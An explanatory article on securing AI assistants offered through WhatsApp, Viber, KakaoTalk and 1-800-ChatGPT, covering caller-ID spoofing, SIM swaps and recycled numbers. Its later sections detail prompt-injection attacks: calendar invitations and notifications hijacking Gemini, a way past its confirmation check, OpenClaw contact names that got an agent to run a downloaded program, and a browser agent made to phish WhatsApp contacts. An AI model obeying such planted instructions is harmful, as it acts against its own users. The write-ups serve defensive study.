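# Securing AI assistants offered to the public through messaging apps and voice calls

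## How does an AI assistant reach people through a chat app or a phone call?

An AI assistant is a service that answers people in ordinary language and may act for them. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI opened ChatGPT, the best-known assistant, to the public as a website in November 2022 and later added phone apps. Since late 2024, people have also been able to reach ChatGPT through things they already use, such as a messaging app or an ordinary telephone line. Other companies have built assistants into chat apps and phones. Many of these services are free, and some do not require an account.

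OpenAI runs the page, the sign-in and the model on its own website, but a chat app or phone line usually involves another company. The *provider* is the company that runs the assistant and its model. The *channel* is the route by which a person reaches the assistant, and the *channel owner* is the company that runs the messaging app, phone system or network. WhatsApp is a channel, and Meta is its owner. The security of a public assistant depends a good deal on how the provider and the channel owner divide the work, and on how much the assistant can read and do.

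### Contact, built-in feature or personal agent

People message ChatGPT on WhatsApp as they would any other contact. Meta delivers the message to OpenAI, which replies. The assistant receives what the user sends it and nothing from the user's other chats.

Meta AI, in the same app, is a built-in feature. Meta owns the channel, runs the model, and decides where the button sits and which other companies may offer an assistant there. South Korea is planning something similar on a national scale. According to The Business Times' *South Korea bets free AI can loosen ChatGPT's grip*, the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and the internet company Kakao announced plans on 4 September 2026 to give each of the country's 52 million citizens free, unlimited use of AI that can write and converse. Most people would reach it through KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app, which is on 50 million phones.

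KakaoTalk already offers ChatGPT too, as does Viber, a messaging app owned by the Japanese company Rakuten. In both apps, ChatGPT is partly a contact and partly a built-in feature. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in Viber* explains that Viber controls the features, limits and appearance, while OpenAI supplies the answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Kakao* describes a service that OpenAI and Kakao developed together, in which Kakao's policies govern data in Kakao and OpenAI's policies govern the copy of each conversation in ChatGPT.

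A personal agent, by contrast, reads messages that other people send to the user, and it can reply or take other actions in the user's name. Google's Gemini can do some of this on Android phones, with the owner's permission. OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, which a person runs on their own machine and talks to through a chat app. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw, when connected to WhatsApp and the workplace chat service Slack, can fetch material by itself from web pages, messages and other applications. So a stranger normally needs the user to pass on any text meant for ChatGPT on WhatsApp, but may be able to get text to a personal agent just by messaging its owner.

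### The history of 1-800-ChatGPT

OpenAI launched phone and WhatsApp access to ChatGPT on 18 December 2024. The number, 1-800-242-8478, spells CHATGPT on a keypad. Quartz reported that the idea came from a hack week, when staff try out their own projects, and that the team had built the service only a few weeks before the launch. Axios' *Now you can ring up ChatGPT, too* reported that anyone with a US phone number could call without an account and talk free for 15 minutes a month. Earlier, TellMe, which Microsoft later bought, offered web search by phone until 2012, and Google ran a similar service until 2010.

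OpenAI's 1-800-ChatGPT line worked from any handset, including an old flip phone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT to WhatsApp*. People could reach the number by calling or through WhatsApp, but not by ordinary text message, according to 9to5Google's *You can now talk to ‘1-800-ChatGPT’ on WhatsApp*. The WhatsApp contact was open to users around the world and took only text at first. OpenAI later let people send it pictures and voice messages, which it answered in writing, and link the chat to a ChatGPT account for more use, according to Engadget's *WhatsApp brings image and voice inputs to its ChatGPT integration*.

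Then Meta changed WhatsApp's terms. OpenAI announced in *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (October 2025) that ChatGPT's WhatsApp contact would close after 15 January 2026. WhatsApp could not export the chats, so users who wanted to keep them had to link a ChatGPT account before the deadline. Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity also lost access, and only Meta's own assistant stayed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access for competitors (ABC News, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026), and ChatGPT returned on 13 July.

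ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp only in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. OpenAI decides who can use it by the country code of the person's WhatsApp number. An OpenAI statement quoted in Adnkronos' *ChatGPT di nuovo su WhatsApp in UE* also mentions Switzerland, but OpenAI's published terms, *1-800-ChatGPT*, did not as of early September 2026. Those terms give callers from the United States and Canada 30 free minutes a month on the phone line. The allowance had already doubled to that amount by June, according to an earlier version of the terms. So a person in Ohio can now call ChatGPT but cannot message it on WhatsApp, and the reverse is true for a person in Italy. OpenAI still labels the service experimental and limits it to people aged 13 and over. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to show no change since.

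While WhatsApp was closed to it, OpenAI moved into other messaging apps. ChatGPT for Kakao started in October 2025, and in June 2026 Kakao let people add ChatGPT to one-to-one and group chats and call on it by typing @ and its name, according to Asia Today's *카카오, 카카오톡 채팅 중 사용가능한 ‘챗GPT 챗봇’ 기능 선봬*. On 7 July, Viber added a ChatGPT contact, the same @ mention and smaller functions such as translation. Nearly all of them work without an account, according to Rakuten Viber's *ChatGPT is now in Viber* (2026).

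### How many people use these services

ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of 2 December, gives the largest figure: more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, with more than 100 million paying customers. It does not show how many of those users reach ChatGPT through a chat app or talk instead of typing.

Figures for messaging are smaller and older. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users overall that month, so WhatsApp accounted for at most roughly one in sixteen of them, and probably fewer, since the 50 million seems to include people who tried it once and left. On KakaoTalk, more than 11 million people had signed up by May 2026, according to Asia Today. This is also a running total, so it is weak evidence of how many still use it.

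Voice use is harder to count. Segye Ilbo's *‘지브리 프로필’ 만든 게 엊그제 같은데…국내 MAU 1900만 시대 열었다* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's review of the year, South Koreans spent more than twice as long in voice conversations with ChatGPT as the year before. The review did not include the number of voice users. The same article puts monthly users of the ChatGPT mobile app in South Korea at about 18.76 million in October 2026, an outside estimate that includes both text and voice users but excludes the website. There appears to be no public count of callers to 1-800-ChatGPT.

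### The path of a text message

Suppose someone in a Viber group types @ChatGPT and asks where to watch tonight's match. The message goes over a mobile or home internet connection to Rakuten Viber, which delivers it to the group and also passes it to OpenAI. Rakuten Viber says it sends OpenAI only that message, or recent messages that mention ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the data sent along may include the time, an approximate location such as a city, and a hashed user ID, which is a scrambled code that stands for the user.

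OpenAI's software assembles the model's input, which contains the provider's standing instructions to the assistant and the user's question. Providers commonly also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. The assistant's model then writes its answer piece by piece, and OpenAI sends the answer to Rakuten Viber, which shows it in the group in a different style from human messages. Everyone in the group can read it and reply.

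Other Viber functions send more to OpenAI. Someone who has fallen behind in a busy group can ask for a private summary of the unread messages. Viber must send those messages to OpenAI for ChatGPT to summarize them, so one member's request shares what the other members wrote.

Meta has the same role on WhatsApp that Rakuten Viber has on Viber. OpenAI connects through Meta's service for businesses to exchange messages with customers. WhatsApp encrypts messages in transit, but the user's encrypted conversation is with a company's server instead of a friend's phone.

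### The path of a phone call

When someone calls 1-800-ChatGPT, their phone company looks up the toll-free number and hands the call to the telephone company that serves OpenAI. OpenAI does not name that company on its help page. The sound then travels as a stream of data to OpenAI's servers, where a model produces a spoken reply that travels back the same way. This continues until someone hangs up or the free minutes run out. OpenAI gives a notice as the limit approaches.

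A phone call gives the service the caller's number. On one of its phone lines, OpenAI stores calls and transcripts for a limited period, may review them to prevent abuse, and associates them with that number. Its second line, for questions about its products, has nearly opposite terms. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, the company may use those calls to train its models but detaches them from the caller's number.

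A phone call also sends the model background sound, such as a television or other people talking in the room. OpenAI advises people to call from a quiet place because this noise may trigger replies they did not intend.

### Transcribing speech first, or taking in sound directly

There are two main ways to build an assistant that talks. The older one, as Chen and colleagues describe it, is a text-based pipeline. One program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. Each step adds delay, and the transcript leaves out information that isn't in the words, such as tone of voice or background sounds.

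A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces sound directly, without first turning speech into text. Chen and colleagues distinguish several ways to put sound into a form that a language model can process. Some models cut the sound into short stretches and match each one to an entry in a fixed list, which turns speech into a string of numbered units like those a language model uses for written words. This is efficient but loses detail. Other models use a small additional network to convert measurements of the sound directly into the kind of numbers the model uses for words, which preserves more of the acoustic detail. A third group combines the two methods. For output, the model generates units of text and sound at the same time or alternately, and a final step produces the audible speech.

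Axios reported at launch that 1-800-ChatGPT used OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, a speech-to-speech system. OpenAI does not name the current model on its help page. It is less clear how ChatGPT processes voice messages sent through WhatsApp, since either a pipeline or a model that processes audio directly could reply in text.

A pipeline always produces a transcript before the language model starts work, and a safety classifier can check it. A speech-to-speech model, however, can respond to anything in the sound, including things that would never appear in a transcript.

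### Where memory and tools come in

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. An assistant seems to follow a conversation because the provider's software resends the earlier messages with each new one. An assistant with long-term memory also stores facts and instructions and uses them in later conversations, perhaps weeks afterwards and on another device.

Linking an account often connects a messaging chat to the user's history with the assistant elsewhere. A user who connects a ChatGPT account to Viber gets higher limits, and conversations in Viber's ChatGPT tab are then saved to the account's history and may feed its memory if the user has enabled that feature. The Decoder noted that linking an account on WhatsApp lets the chat draw on context OpenAI already holds. What a person types in a messaging app can therefore affect the answers they later get on a laptop.

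A tool is a function the assistant can call to act outside the conversation. The provider's software gives the model a list of available tools. When one seems useful, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the details, and the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. For example, if someone in KakaoTalk asks for a hotel with an ocean view in Gangneung, ChatGPT can search Kakao's booking service and return a link. Other Kakao tools find places on a map, suggest gifts or look up music. Kakao receives the details it needs for each request.

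In Kakao's case, the person still has to follow the link and finish the booking. Some other assistants carry out the action themselves. Chen and colleagues describe commercial voice agents that can call tools directly from speech. The more an assistant can do without a person completing the task, the more harm a mistaken or planted instruction can cause.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly in securing these services. A *jailbreak* is an attempt by the user to make the assistant break its provider's rules. For example, a quiz assistant may be required not to reveal an answer until the player has guessed. A player who gets the answer early by pretending to be the quizmaster has jailbroken the assistant.

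*Prompt injection* happens when someone other than the user hides instructions in material the assistant reads or hears, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a recipe on a web page where the author has hidden a line telling any AI to finish with a poem about cats. If the summary ends with a poem about cats, the injection has worked, and the user may have no idea where the poem came from.

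Security writers do not all use these terms in the same way. Chen and colleagues call a jailbreak one form of "direct" prompt injection and use "indirect" for an attack by a third party, but the underlying distinction is the same. A jailbreaker is the user and controls everything that goes into the model, while a third party controls only some of it, such as a web page or a recording, and has to guess what the user will ask. The third party may also have to hide the attack from a user who is present.

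Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream, with no firm boundary between them. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is especially pronounced with audio, since a single recording can be both the thing the user wants examined and a spoken command. They also observe that a hijacked assistant may do harm without breaking its safety policy. For example, an email containing someone's holiday dates breaks no content rule, even if the assistant sends it to a burglar. A safety classifier that looks for forbidden content may catch a jailbreak but could easily miss that email.

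## How do the assistant and the user know who they are talking to?

Knowing who the user is helps an assistant distinguish a jailbreak, which comes from the user, from a prompt injection, which comes from someone else. On a website, the provider can ask people to log in. Someone who calls 1-800-ChatGPT or messages it on WhatsApp may have no account, in which case the main thing OpenAI knows about them is their phone number.

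OpenAI files calls under that number, does not let people unlink a number from an OpenAI account, and may block a number if it believes the caller has broken its terms. Callers must be at least 13, although they do not have to log in.

### What a phone number proves

A phone company assigns a number to a subscriber, so at best the number shows that a call or message came through that subscription. It does not show who was holding the phone, how old they were, or whether the same person had the number last year.

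WhatsApp and the telephone network establish a user's number in different ways. To open a WhatsApp account, a person enters a code that WhatsApp sends to the number, which shows that they could receive messages there at the time. On an ordinary call, the network where the call starts supplies the caller's number, and the receiving side has traditionally accepted it without checking.

### Forged caller ID

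Forging caller ID, or "spoofing", means displaying a number other than the one a call comes from. It is sometimes legitimate, as when a business shows its main number on every outgoing call. Criminals do it to impersonate someone the recipient trusts.

A caller who forges their number hears the assistant's reply. Lee and Narayanan (2021), in *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers*, note that some automated customer service lines, such as those for credit cards, read out sensitive account information as soon as the caller ID matches a customer. An assistant that greeted callers with what it remembered about their number would have the same weakness. OpenAI's terms for 1-800-ChatGPT do not mention memory, so the likely harm there is smaller. OpenAI would file the forger's conversation under the victim's number and might block that number for something the forger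 said.

Phone companies in the United States try to prevent callers from forging their numbers with a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN. Their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company that puts a call onto an internet-based phone network attaches a signed packet containing the company's name, the calling number and a grade of A, B or C. The company at the receiving end checks the signature with a public key and can use the result when deciding whether to block or label the call.

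An A grade means the signing company knows its customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B grade means the company knows the customer but not whether the customer has the right to use the number. A C grade means the company knows only where the call entered its network. The signature proves which company gave the grade, but the receiving side still has to trust that company's judgment.

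Many calls arrive with no signature, partly because STIR/SHAKEN does not work on older, non-internet networks. The telecoms software company TransNexus publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share it had seen, and 33.8% had an A grade, up from 30.1% in December 2025. If an assistant revealed stored information only to callers with an A grade, it would withhold that information on about two thirds of the calls in this data.

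The result would depend heavily on the caller's phone company. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that phone companies signed 85% of calls between the largest US carriers in 2025, and that 93% of those signed calls had an A grade. About 79% of all calls between the largest carriers therefore had an A-grade signature. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of calls were signed.

An A grade is also less reliable than its definition suggests. TransNexus found that the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls (automated, often fraudulent calls) gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the grades into its rules, setting stricter requirements for awarding them and cutting off phone companies that let illegal calls through.

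### SIM swapping

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminal holds. Lee and Narayanan describe weak identity checks at some carriers, such as asking the caller to name two recently dialed numbers. After the swap, the criminal receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes. Caller-ID signatures don't help, because the criminal's calls really do come from the victim's number and can receive an A grade.

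The criminal can also register the number on WhatsApp from another phone. WhatsApp keeps old chats on the victim's phone and in any backup the victim has made, so they do not move with the number. But the assistant's provider has its own copy of what people told the assistant. If the assistant draws on earlier conversations whenever it gets a message from that number, the criminal can find out what the victim said by asking. Users can make this harder by setting a PIN that WhatsApp requests when someone registers their number again.

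The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 971 SIM-swap complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, about one in every thousand complaints that year. Losses were about $17.4 million, or roughly $17,900 per complaint. The true number of SIM swaps is probably higher, because many victims don't report and some may file under another heading, such as account takeover. Even so, a SIM swap takes effort and targets one person, and most criminals who attempt one probably want money from a bank or cryptocurrency account. An assistant would be a more attractive target if its memory held passwords or financial details, or if it could make payments.

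### Recycled numbers

A number can also change hands without any crime. Subscribers in the United States give up or lose about 35 million numbers a year, according to FCC figures cited by Lee and Narayanan. Phone companies must wait at least 45 days before giving a number to someone new, and may wait up to 90 days for a personal number.

Lee and Narayanan, at Princeton University, sampled 259 phone numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to new subscribers. They checked each one for accounts at popular websites, personal details on people-search services and leaked passwords. They found existing accounts for 171 of the numbers and leaked login details for 100. In all, 215 were recycled and open to at least one of the three attacks they tested. An attacker needed only the carriers' ordinary web pages for changing a number and did not have to exploit a software flaw.

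They then monitored 200 recycled numbers for a week, and nearly 10% received private or security-related calls or texts meant for the previous owner. The study is five years old and covers only two carriers. Both responded by reminding customers to update their accounts when they change numbers, which only helps if customers do it. According to Commsrisk's *Research Shows Recycling Phone Numbers Threatens Privacy*, Lee and Narayanan concluded that online services should stop treating a correct code from a text message as proof of who the user is.

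The same problem could affect an assistant that relies on phone numbers. OpenAI does not disclose how long it keeps calls. If it keeps them for longer than the 45-day wait, a new owner's calls could be added to a record that still contains the previous owner's. People who have connected an account also cannot unlink their old number when they give it up. Lee and Narayanan cite a survey in which 72 of 195 people reported bad experiences with recycled numbers, including being unable to sign up for a service because someone's account already used the number.

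Lee and Narayanan also warn about people who change their number to escape an abusive partner. The abuser can wait until the old number becomes available and then claim it. If an assistant continued the previous owner's conversations with whoever held the number, the abuser might learn what the victim had asked about lawyers, money or places to stay.

### Shared phones

Families share phones, and an office may show one number for everyone who works there. OpenAI would associate all the users' calls with the shared number. If one member of a household asked OpenAI for the data held under that number, OpenAI would need other evidence to separate that person's calls from the rest of the household's.

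A written chat exposes more to other people in the home than a call does. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can scroll through a WhatsApp conversation with ChatGPT, whereas a call leaves only an entry in the call log. But people nearby can overhear a call.

### What OpenAI's rules can enforce

OpenAI can apply its limits by country quite precisely because the start of a phone number shows which country issued it. The number does not show where the person is, since someone who moves from Rome to Chicago may keep an Italian number, but the limits do not depend on location.

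The minimum age is much harder to enforce. A phone number doesn't show the user's age, and a child may be using a parent's phone or a number on a parent's contract. OpenAI could act if a caller mentioned being ten years old, or could try to estimate age from a voice, but its terms describe no such check. Without one, the rule mostly notifies parents and gives OpenAI grounds for ending a conversation. OpenAI could require an account with proof of age, but then a telephone would no longer be enough to use the service.

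Blocking a phone number works against a person who has only one and does not want to change it, but does little against someone who can easily get another. It can also punish the wrong person if the number was forged, shared or recently reassigned. People who think OpenAI has blocked them by mistake can appeal through its help page. The new owner of a reassigned number would have to show that they did not have it when the violation took place, which might take a bill or contract from the phone company.

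### Recognizing a caller's voice

A phone assistant could in principle check the caller's voice as well as the number. Checking the voice is called *speaker verification*. It starts with enrollment, in which a person speaks for a while and software turns the recording into a set of numbers that describes the voice. When someone later calls and claims to be that person, the software describes the caller's voice in the same way, calculates how similar the two descriptions are, and accepts the caller if the score reaches a set threshold.

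A bad line or a heavy cold can lower the real person's voice-match score, and some strangers sound like that person. A *false accept* lets a stranger in, and a *false reject* turns the real person away. Raising the score needed to pass reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly rejects 1% of genuine calls and wrongly accepts 1% of strangers' attempts. Out of 100,000 genuine calls, it would turn away 1,000. A stranger would have nearly a 10% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.

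These odds assume that the caller first claims to be a particular person, usually through the phone number. Without a number, the software would have to compare the voice with everyone enrolled. With a million people enrolled and the same 1% error rate, about 10,000 strangers would match. So on a service of this size, a voice check can support a phone number but not replace it.

Voice cloning makes false accepts far more likely. A cloning program uses a recording of someone to produce new speech in their voice, so an impostor can score about as high as the real person. A higher threshold would then shut out the real person too. An operator can add a detector for artificial speech, but it will also make mistakes, and some people with speech disabilities use artificial voices for legitimate calls.

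Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) decided against relying on enrolled voices in *Piggybacking on Perception*, a study of commands hidden in the sound around a user. They argue that enrollment is impractical because voice assistants often serve passing users or several people, and they cite earlier research, rather than their own tests, to show that fake voices can defeat the check. They add that many speaker verification systems need a set phrase, work poorly in noise and introduce delays. Their defense instead checks whether the same speaker gives all the instructions, which can expose an intruder but does not establish who the main speaker is.

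Criminals use cloned voices, but fraud figures do not measure how often those voices fool verification software. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. That total covers voice clones along with the other tools the bureau says scammers use, such as fake profiles and identity documents, according to FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

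A provider can require a separate sign-in for access to memory and account history, so that it doesn't have to rely on the caller's number or voice. Lee and Narayanan point out that authenticator apps, which generate login codes on the user's device, remain safe to use when a number is reassigned to someone else. Callers who did not sign in could still ask general questions, but the assistant would not remember them. People with basic phones might never be able to sign in.

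### How a user can recognize the real assistant

Users also have trouble knowing who they are talking to. Anyone can open a messaging account, name it ChatGPT and add a logo. Good answers don't show that the account is genuine, since an impostor could pass each question to a real assistant and send back the reply while keeping a copy of everything the user wrote.

OpenAI tells people to message its "verified" WhatsApp contact at +1-800-242-8478. The verified mark means that Meta has checked the business behind the account, so users rely on Meta to identify the provider. They also have to know to look for the mark and the number. In Viber and KakaoTalk, people can open ChatGPT from within the app, which makes an impostor easier to avoid.

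ChatGPT is available on WhatsApp only in some places, which may help impostors. Someone in Ohio who has heard that ChatGPT is on WhatsApp cannot use the real contact and may try a convincing copy. At present, any "ChatGPT" that replies to a US number on WhatsApp is very unlikely to be OpenAI's.

Dialing the number yourself is much safer than trusting an incoming call, because a forger can make 1-800-242-8478 (1-800-ChatGPT) appear on someone's screen but cannot normally redirect calls made to it. OpenAI describes the number as a line that people call, so anyone who receives a call that appears to come from it should hang up and dial the number themselves.

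Reports of fake AI assistants operating on WhatsApp or by phone are hard to find. Such assistants may be rare, or nobody may be counting them, since the FBI's list of crime types has no category for them. The FBI does count complaints about people who pose as technical or customer support, a role close to an assistant's. It received 47,794 of these complaints in 2025, with losses of more than $2.1 billion.

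WhatsApp now gives users some help in judging strangers. Pavithran, in *All iPhone users urged to update WhatsApp now after ‘extremely sophisticated’ cyberattack*, describes a "safety overview" that appears when someone the user may not know adds them to a group. The overview shows who sent the invitation, when the group began and how many members it has, and lets the user leave without reading the messages.

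### Flaws that made false messages more convincing

Flaws in a messaging app sometimes help scammers. In November 2026 WhatsApp disclosed one in its Android apps, CVE-2026-23871, which its security team found while breaking up a scam campaign. Infobae's *“Click to WhatsApp”, la estafa que se puede evitar hoy* (2026) explains that the flaw involved advertisements on Meta's platforms that open a WhatsApp chat with a business. WhatsApp did not fully check outside web addresses in replies connected with these ads, so a scammer could send a doctored reply that made the recipient's phone load media from the scammer's server, which revealed the phone's IP address.

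An IP address identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location, but not a home address. WhatsApp believes that a scammer used the flaw to make messages more credible, but did not explain how. The scammer may have mentioned the victim's city or internet company. WhatsApp also did not disclose how many people the scammer targeted or whether the scammer got their data.

The flaw affects WhatsApp and WhatsApp Business for Android before version 2.26.17.4. Another fix disclosed at the same time came in version 2.26.35.74, so the fix for this flaw had probably been available for a while by November. Facebook, Inc. rated the flaw 3.5 out of 10, which is low. That rating covers the technical damage, but a small leak of personal information can matter much more to a scammer trying to win a victim's trust.

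An earlier flaw involved the messages WhatsApp uses to display AI answers. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-23866* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, WhatsApp did not fully check AI responses containing Instagram videos. One user could have used this to make another user's phone load media from any web address. The entry classes the problem as a failure to verify where a communication came from. WhatsApp had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

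A third flaw affected how WhatsApp checks that it is connected to a genuine Meta AI server. The app examines a certificate that should trace back to the manufacturer of the server's hardware. Infobae reports that someone inside Meta's infrastructure could have got past the check with a certificate the manufacturer had not signed. WhatsApp said such a certificate would first have had to appear in a public log run by a third party, and that every certificate in the log was genuine.

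## Can a message from a stranger take over someone's assistant?

It can if the assistant reads other people's messages and can act for its owner. Researchers have taken control of Google's Gemini with a calendar invitation and with a phone notification. They have also used a comment on the social network X to make a browser agent write to someone's WhatsApp contacts.

An assistant that gets only what its user sends it, such as ChatGPT on WhatsApp, is much less exposed. Viber's summaries of unread group messages, which ChatGPT writes, fall in between because any member of the group could hide an instruction in a message. But ChatGPT only writes a private summary for the person who asked, so the likely harm is that it misleads them.

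### How a message becomes an instruction

When someone asks Gemini on an Android phone whether they have new messages, a tool reads the notifications, and Google's software adds the notification text to the model's input after the user's question. The model may then generate an answer or a request to use another tool.

The software can mark where each part of the input begins and ends, but the model reads those marks in the same stream as everything else. In training, the model learns to follow text in some positions and to treat text in others as material to work on. This usually works, but nothing in the software enforces it. A database has a strict command language, so a programmer can pass it a customer's name in a separate slot that it never treats as a command, but ordinary language has no such slot.

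Messaging makes it much easier for a stranger to get text into that stream. An attacker needs someone's address to email them, and Google Calendar can be set to accept invitations only from known senders. But a notification can come from any app that displays messages, including SMS, which requires only a phone number. Security researcher Or Yair of SafeBreach calls the number of ways in "effectively infinite".

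### The calendar invitation study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini about their meetings, emails or files.

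Gemini divides its work among smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices, and a central model decides which to use. Google had anticipated part of this attack, so one agent cannot start another. But the calendar agent sends its results to the central model, and those results included the planted text. The text was an instruction to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then act. Researchers call this *delayed tool invocation*. The action then appeared to follow from what the user had said.

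Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 attack scenarios into five classes:

- **Short-term context poisoning** affects one conversation. Gemini read abuse aloud and recommended an investment of the attacker's choosing.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** plants something in the assistant's stored facts, so that it affects later conversations.
- **Tool misuse** turns the agent that read the planted text against the user. The calendar agent deleted a meeting.
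- **Automatic agent invocation** uses one agent to reach another. Text that arrived through the calendar opened windows, turned on lights and started a boiler.
- **Automatic app invocation** reaches other apps on an Android phone. Gemini joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the user. It also opened web addresses that gave away the user's rough location, the titles of their meetings and the subject of an email.

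Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate all 14 scenarios in full. They took the memory scenario from another researcher's earlier work and described a self-spreading email attack as something an attacker could build from the parts they had tested.

Nassi and colleagues scored each scenario with a method adapted from car security. The impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Opening a window, for example, gets a "critical" rating because someone could photograph the user at home. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. A grid combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. The table shows the six scores for a typical attack, and the scores they expected after Google or another provider added a set of defenses.

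| What the attacker needs | Without the defenses | With the defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialized processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the defenses work inside) |
| Preparation | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
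| Action by the user | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

Nassi and colleagues rated four scenarios critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. They put the share rated high or above at 73%, although ten out of 14 is 71%. The 73% would fit if they counted the Zoom attack twice, since they triggered it both by invitation and by email. "Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to carry out. They did not estimate how often criminals try it.

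With the defenses, six scenarios fell to medium risk, four to low and four to very low. These new ratings are estimates made on paper, and they are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The average likelihood score is 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "moderately likely" begins. If an attacker needed weeks of preparation instead of months, the average would be 1.33 and all six medium scenarios would become high.

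Google responded with more confirmation steps (questions the user must answer before the assistant acts), stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google said the defenses worked in its internal tests, which included the original attacks and many variations, but it published no figures.

### The notification study

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Yair then tried to get past Google's new defenses by using notifications from messaging apps to attack Gemini's voice assistant. He did not need specialized processors or a doctorate in AI.

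Yair's first attempts used delayed tool invocation, and all of them failed. Then he noticed that Gemini would open a window if it first asked "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes. He inferred that Google's software compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply and allowed the action if the reply made sense as an answer. He could not see the software, so this is his best guess.

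The check relied on the written record of the conversation, but a person using the voice assistant knows only what they hear. Yair found two ways to make the record differ from what the user understood. Gemini could ask the real question in a language the user did not understand, then ask a harmless question in English. It could also put the real question in the text of a link, which Gemini's speech software did not read aloud. In both cases the user said yes to the harmless question, but the record showed them agreeing to open the window.

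Voice also makes this kind of attack easier. Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, so it is natural to reply. People also tend to have notifications read aloud when they cannot look at the phone, such as while driving.

Yair used the method to operate windows, lights and a boiler, open web pages and put the phone into a Zoom call that streamed video. He also wrote to Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar study had not managed to do. In one test Gemini stored a false name for the user, and in another it scheduled a daily 8 p.m. task to read the user's recent messages. The memory belongs to the Google account, so a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on the same person's laptop or smart speaker.

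One attack only required Gemini to read the user's notifications. Gemini announced a fake message and attributed it to someone the user knew. The attacker did not need to know any names, because Gemini could take one from the user's other notifications. A confirmation step would not help, since Gemini is only reading messages aloud, as the user asked. The user may then do what a trusted manager or relative seems to want.

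According to SafeBreach, Google confirmed in November 2025, about three months after receiving the report, that improvements to its classifier had stopped these attacks. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports no evidence that anyone used the method outside research. That is reassuring, though victims would have had trouble noticing some of these attacks because they heard only an odd phrase or a brief error. The study shows that the attacks worked but not how reliably, because SafeBreach did not publish an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim.

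### Contact cards and locations in OpenClaw

People can send contact cards and locations as well as text, and an assistant's software has to turn the cards and locations into words before a model can process them. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* looks at how OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that people control through a chat app, did this.

OpenClaw labeled text from web pages as untrusted, but it inserted contact details and locations directly into the message. It placed a contact's name and number between angle brackets. Because a name can contain an angle bracket, an attacker could write one that seemed to end early and continue with an instruction. The model could not recognize the instruction as part of the name. The owner didn't see the instruction because the chat app displays only the beginning of a long name.

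The attack worked only if the owner shared the contact with OpenClaw, perhaps to ask about the person's business. In Imperva's test, the agent then downloaded a program from the researchers' server and ran it. The program only created an empty file, but a real attacker's program could have done anything OpenClaw had permission to do on that computer. The method also worked with vCards, a common file format for contacts, and with the label on a shared location.

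The instruction failed when Imperva hid it in a picture. Imperva suspects that developers have trained models to resist this well-known trick, while instructions inside contact names are unusual. That explanation is plausible, but Imperva tested only one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and published no success rates. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23. Imperva saw other, unnamed assistants handle contacts and locations in a similar way.

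### A browser agent that messaged WhatsApp contacts

In August 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that could click and type on sites where the user was logged in. Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes a user who asks the agent to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post sends the agent to a site that Zenity built. Instructions there lead it to the browser version of WhatsApp, where it sends a phishing message from the user's account to every contact.

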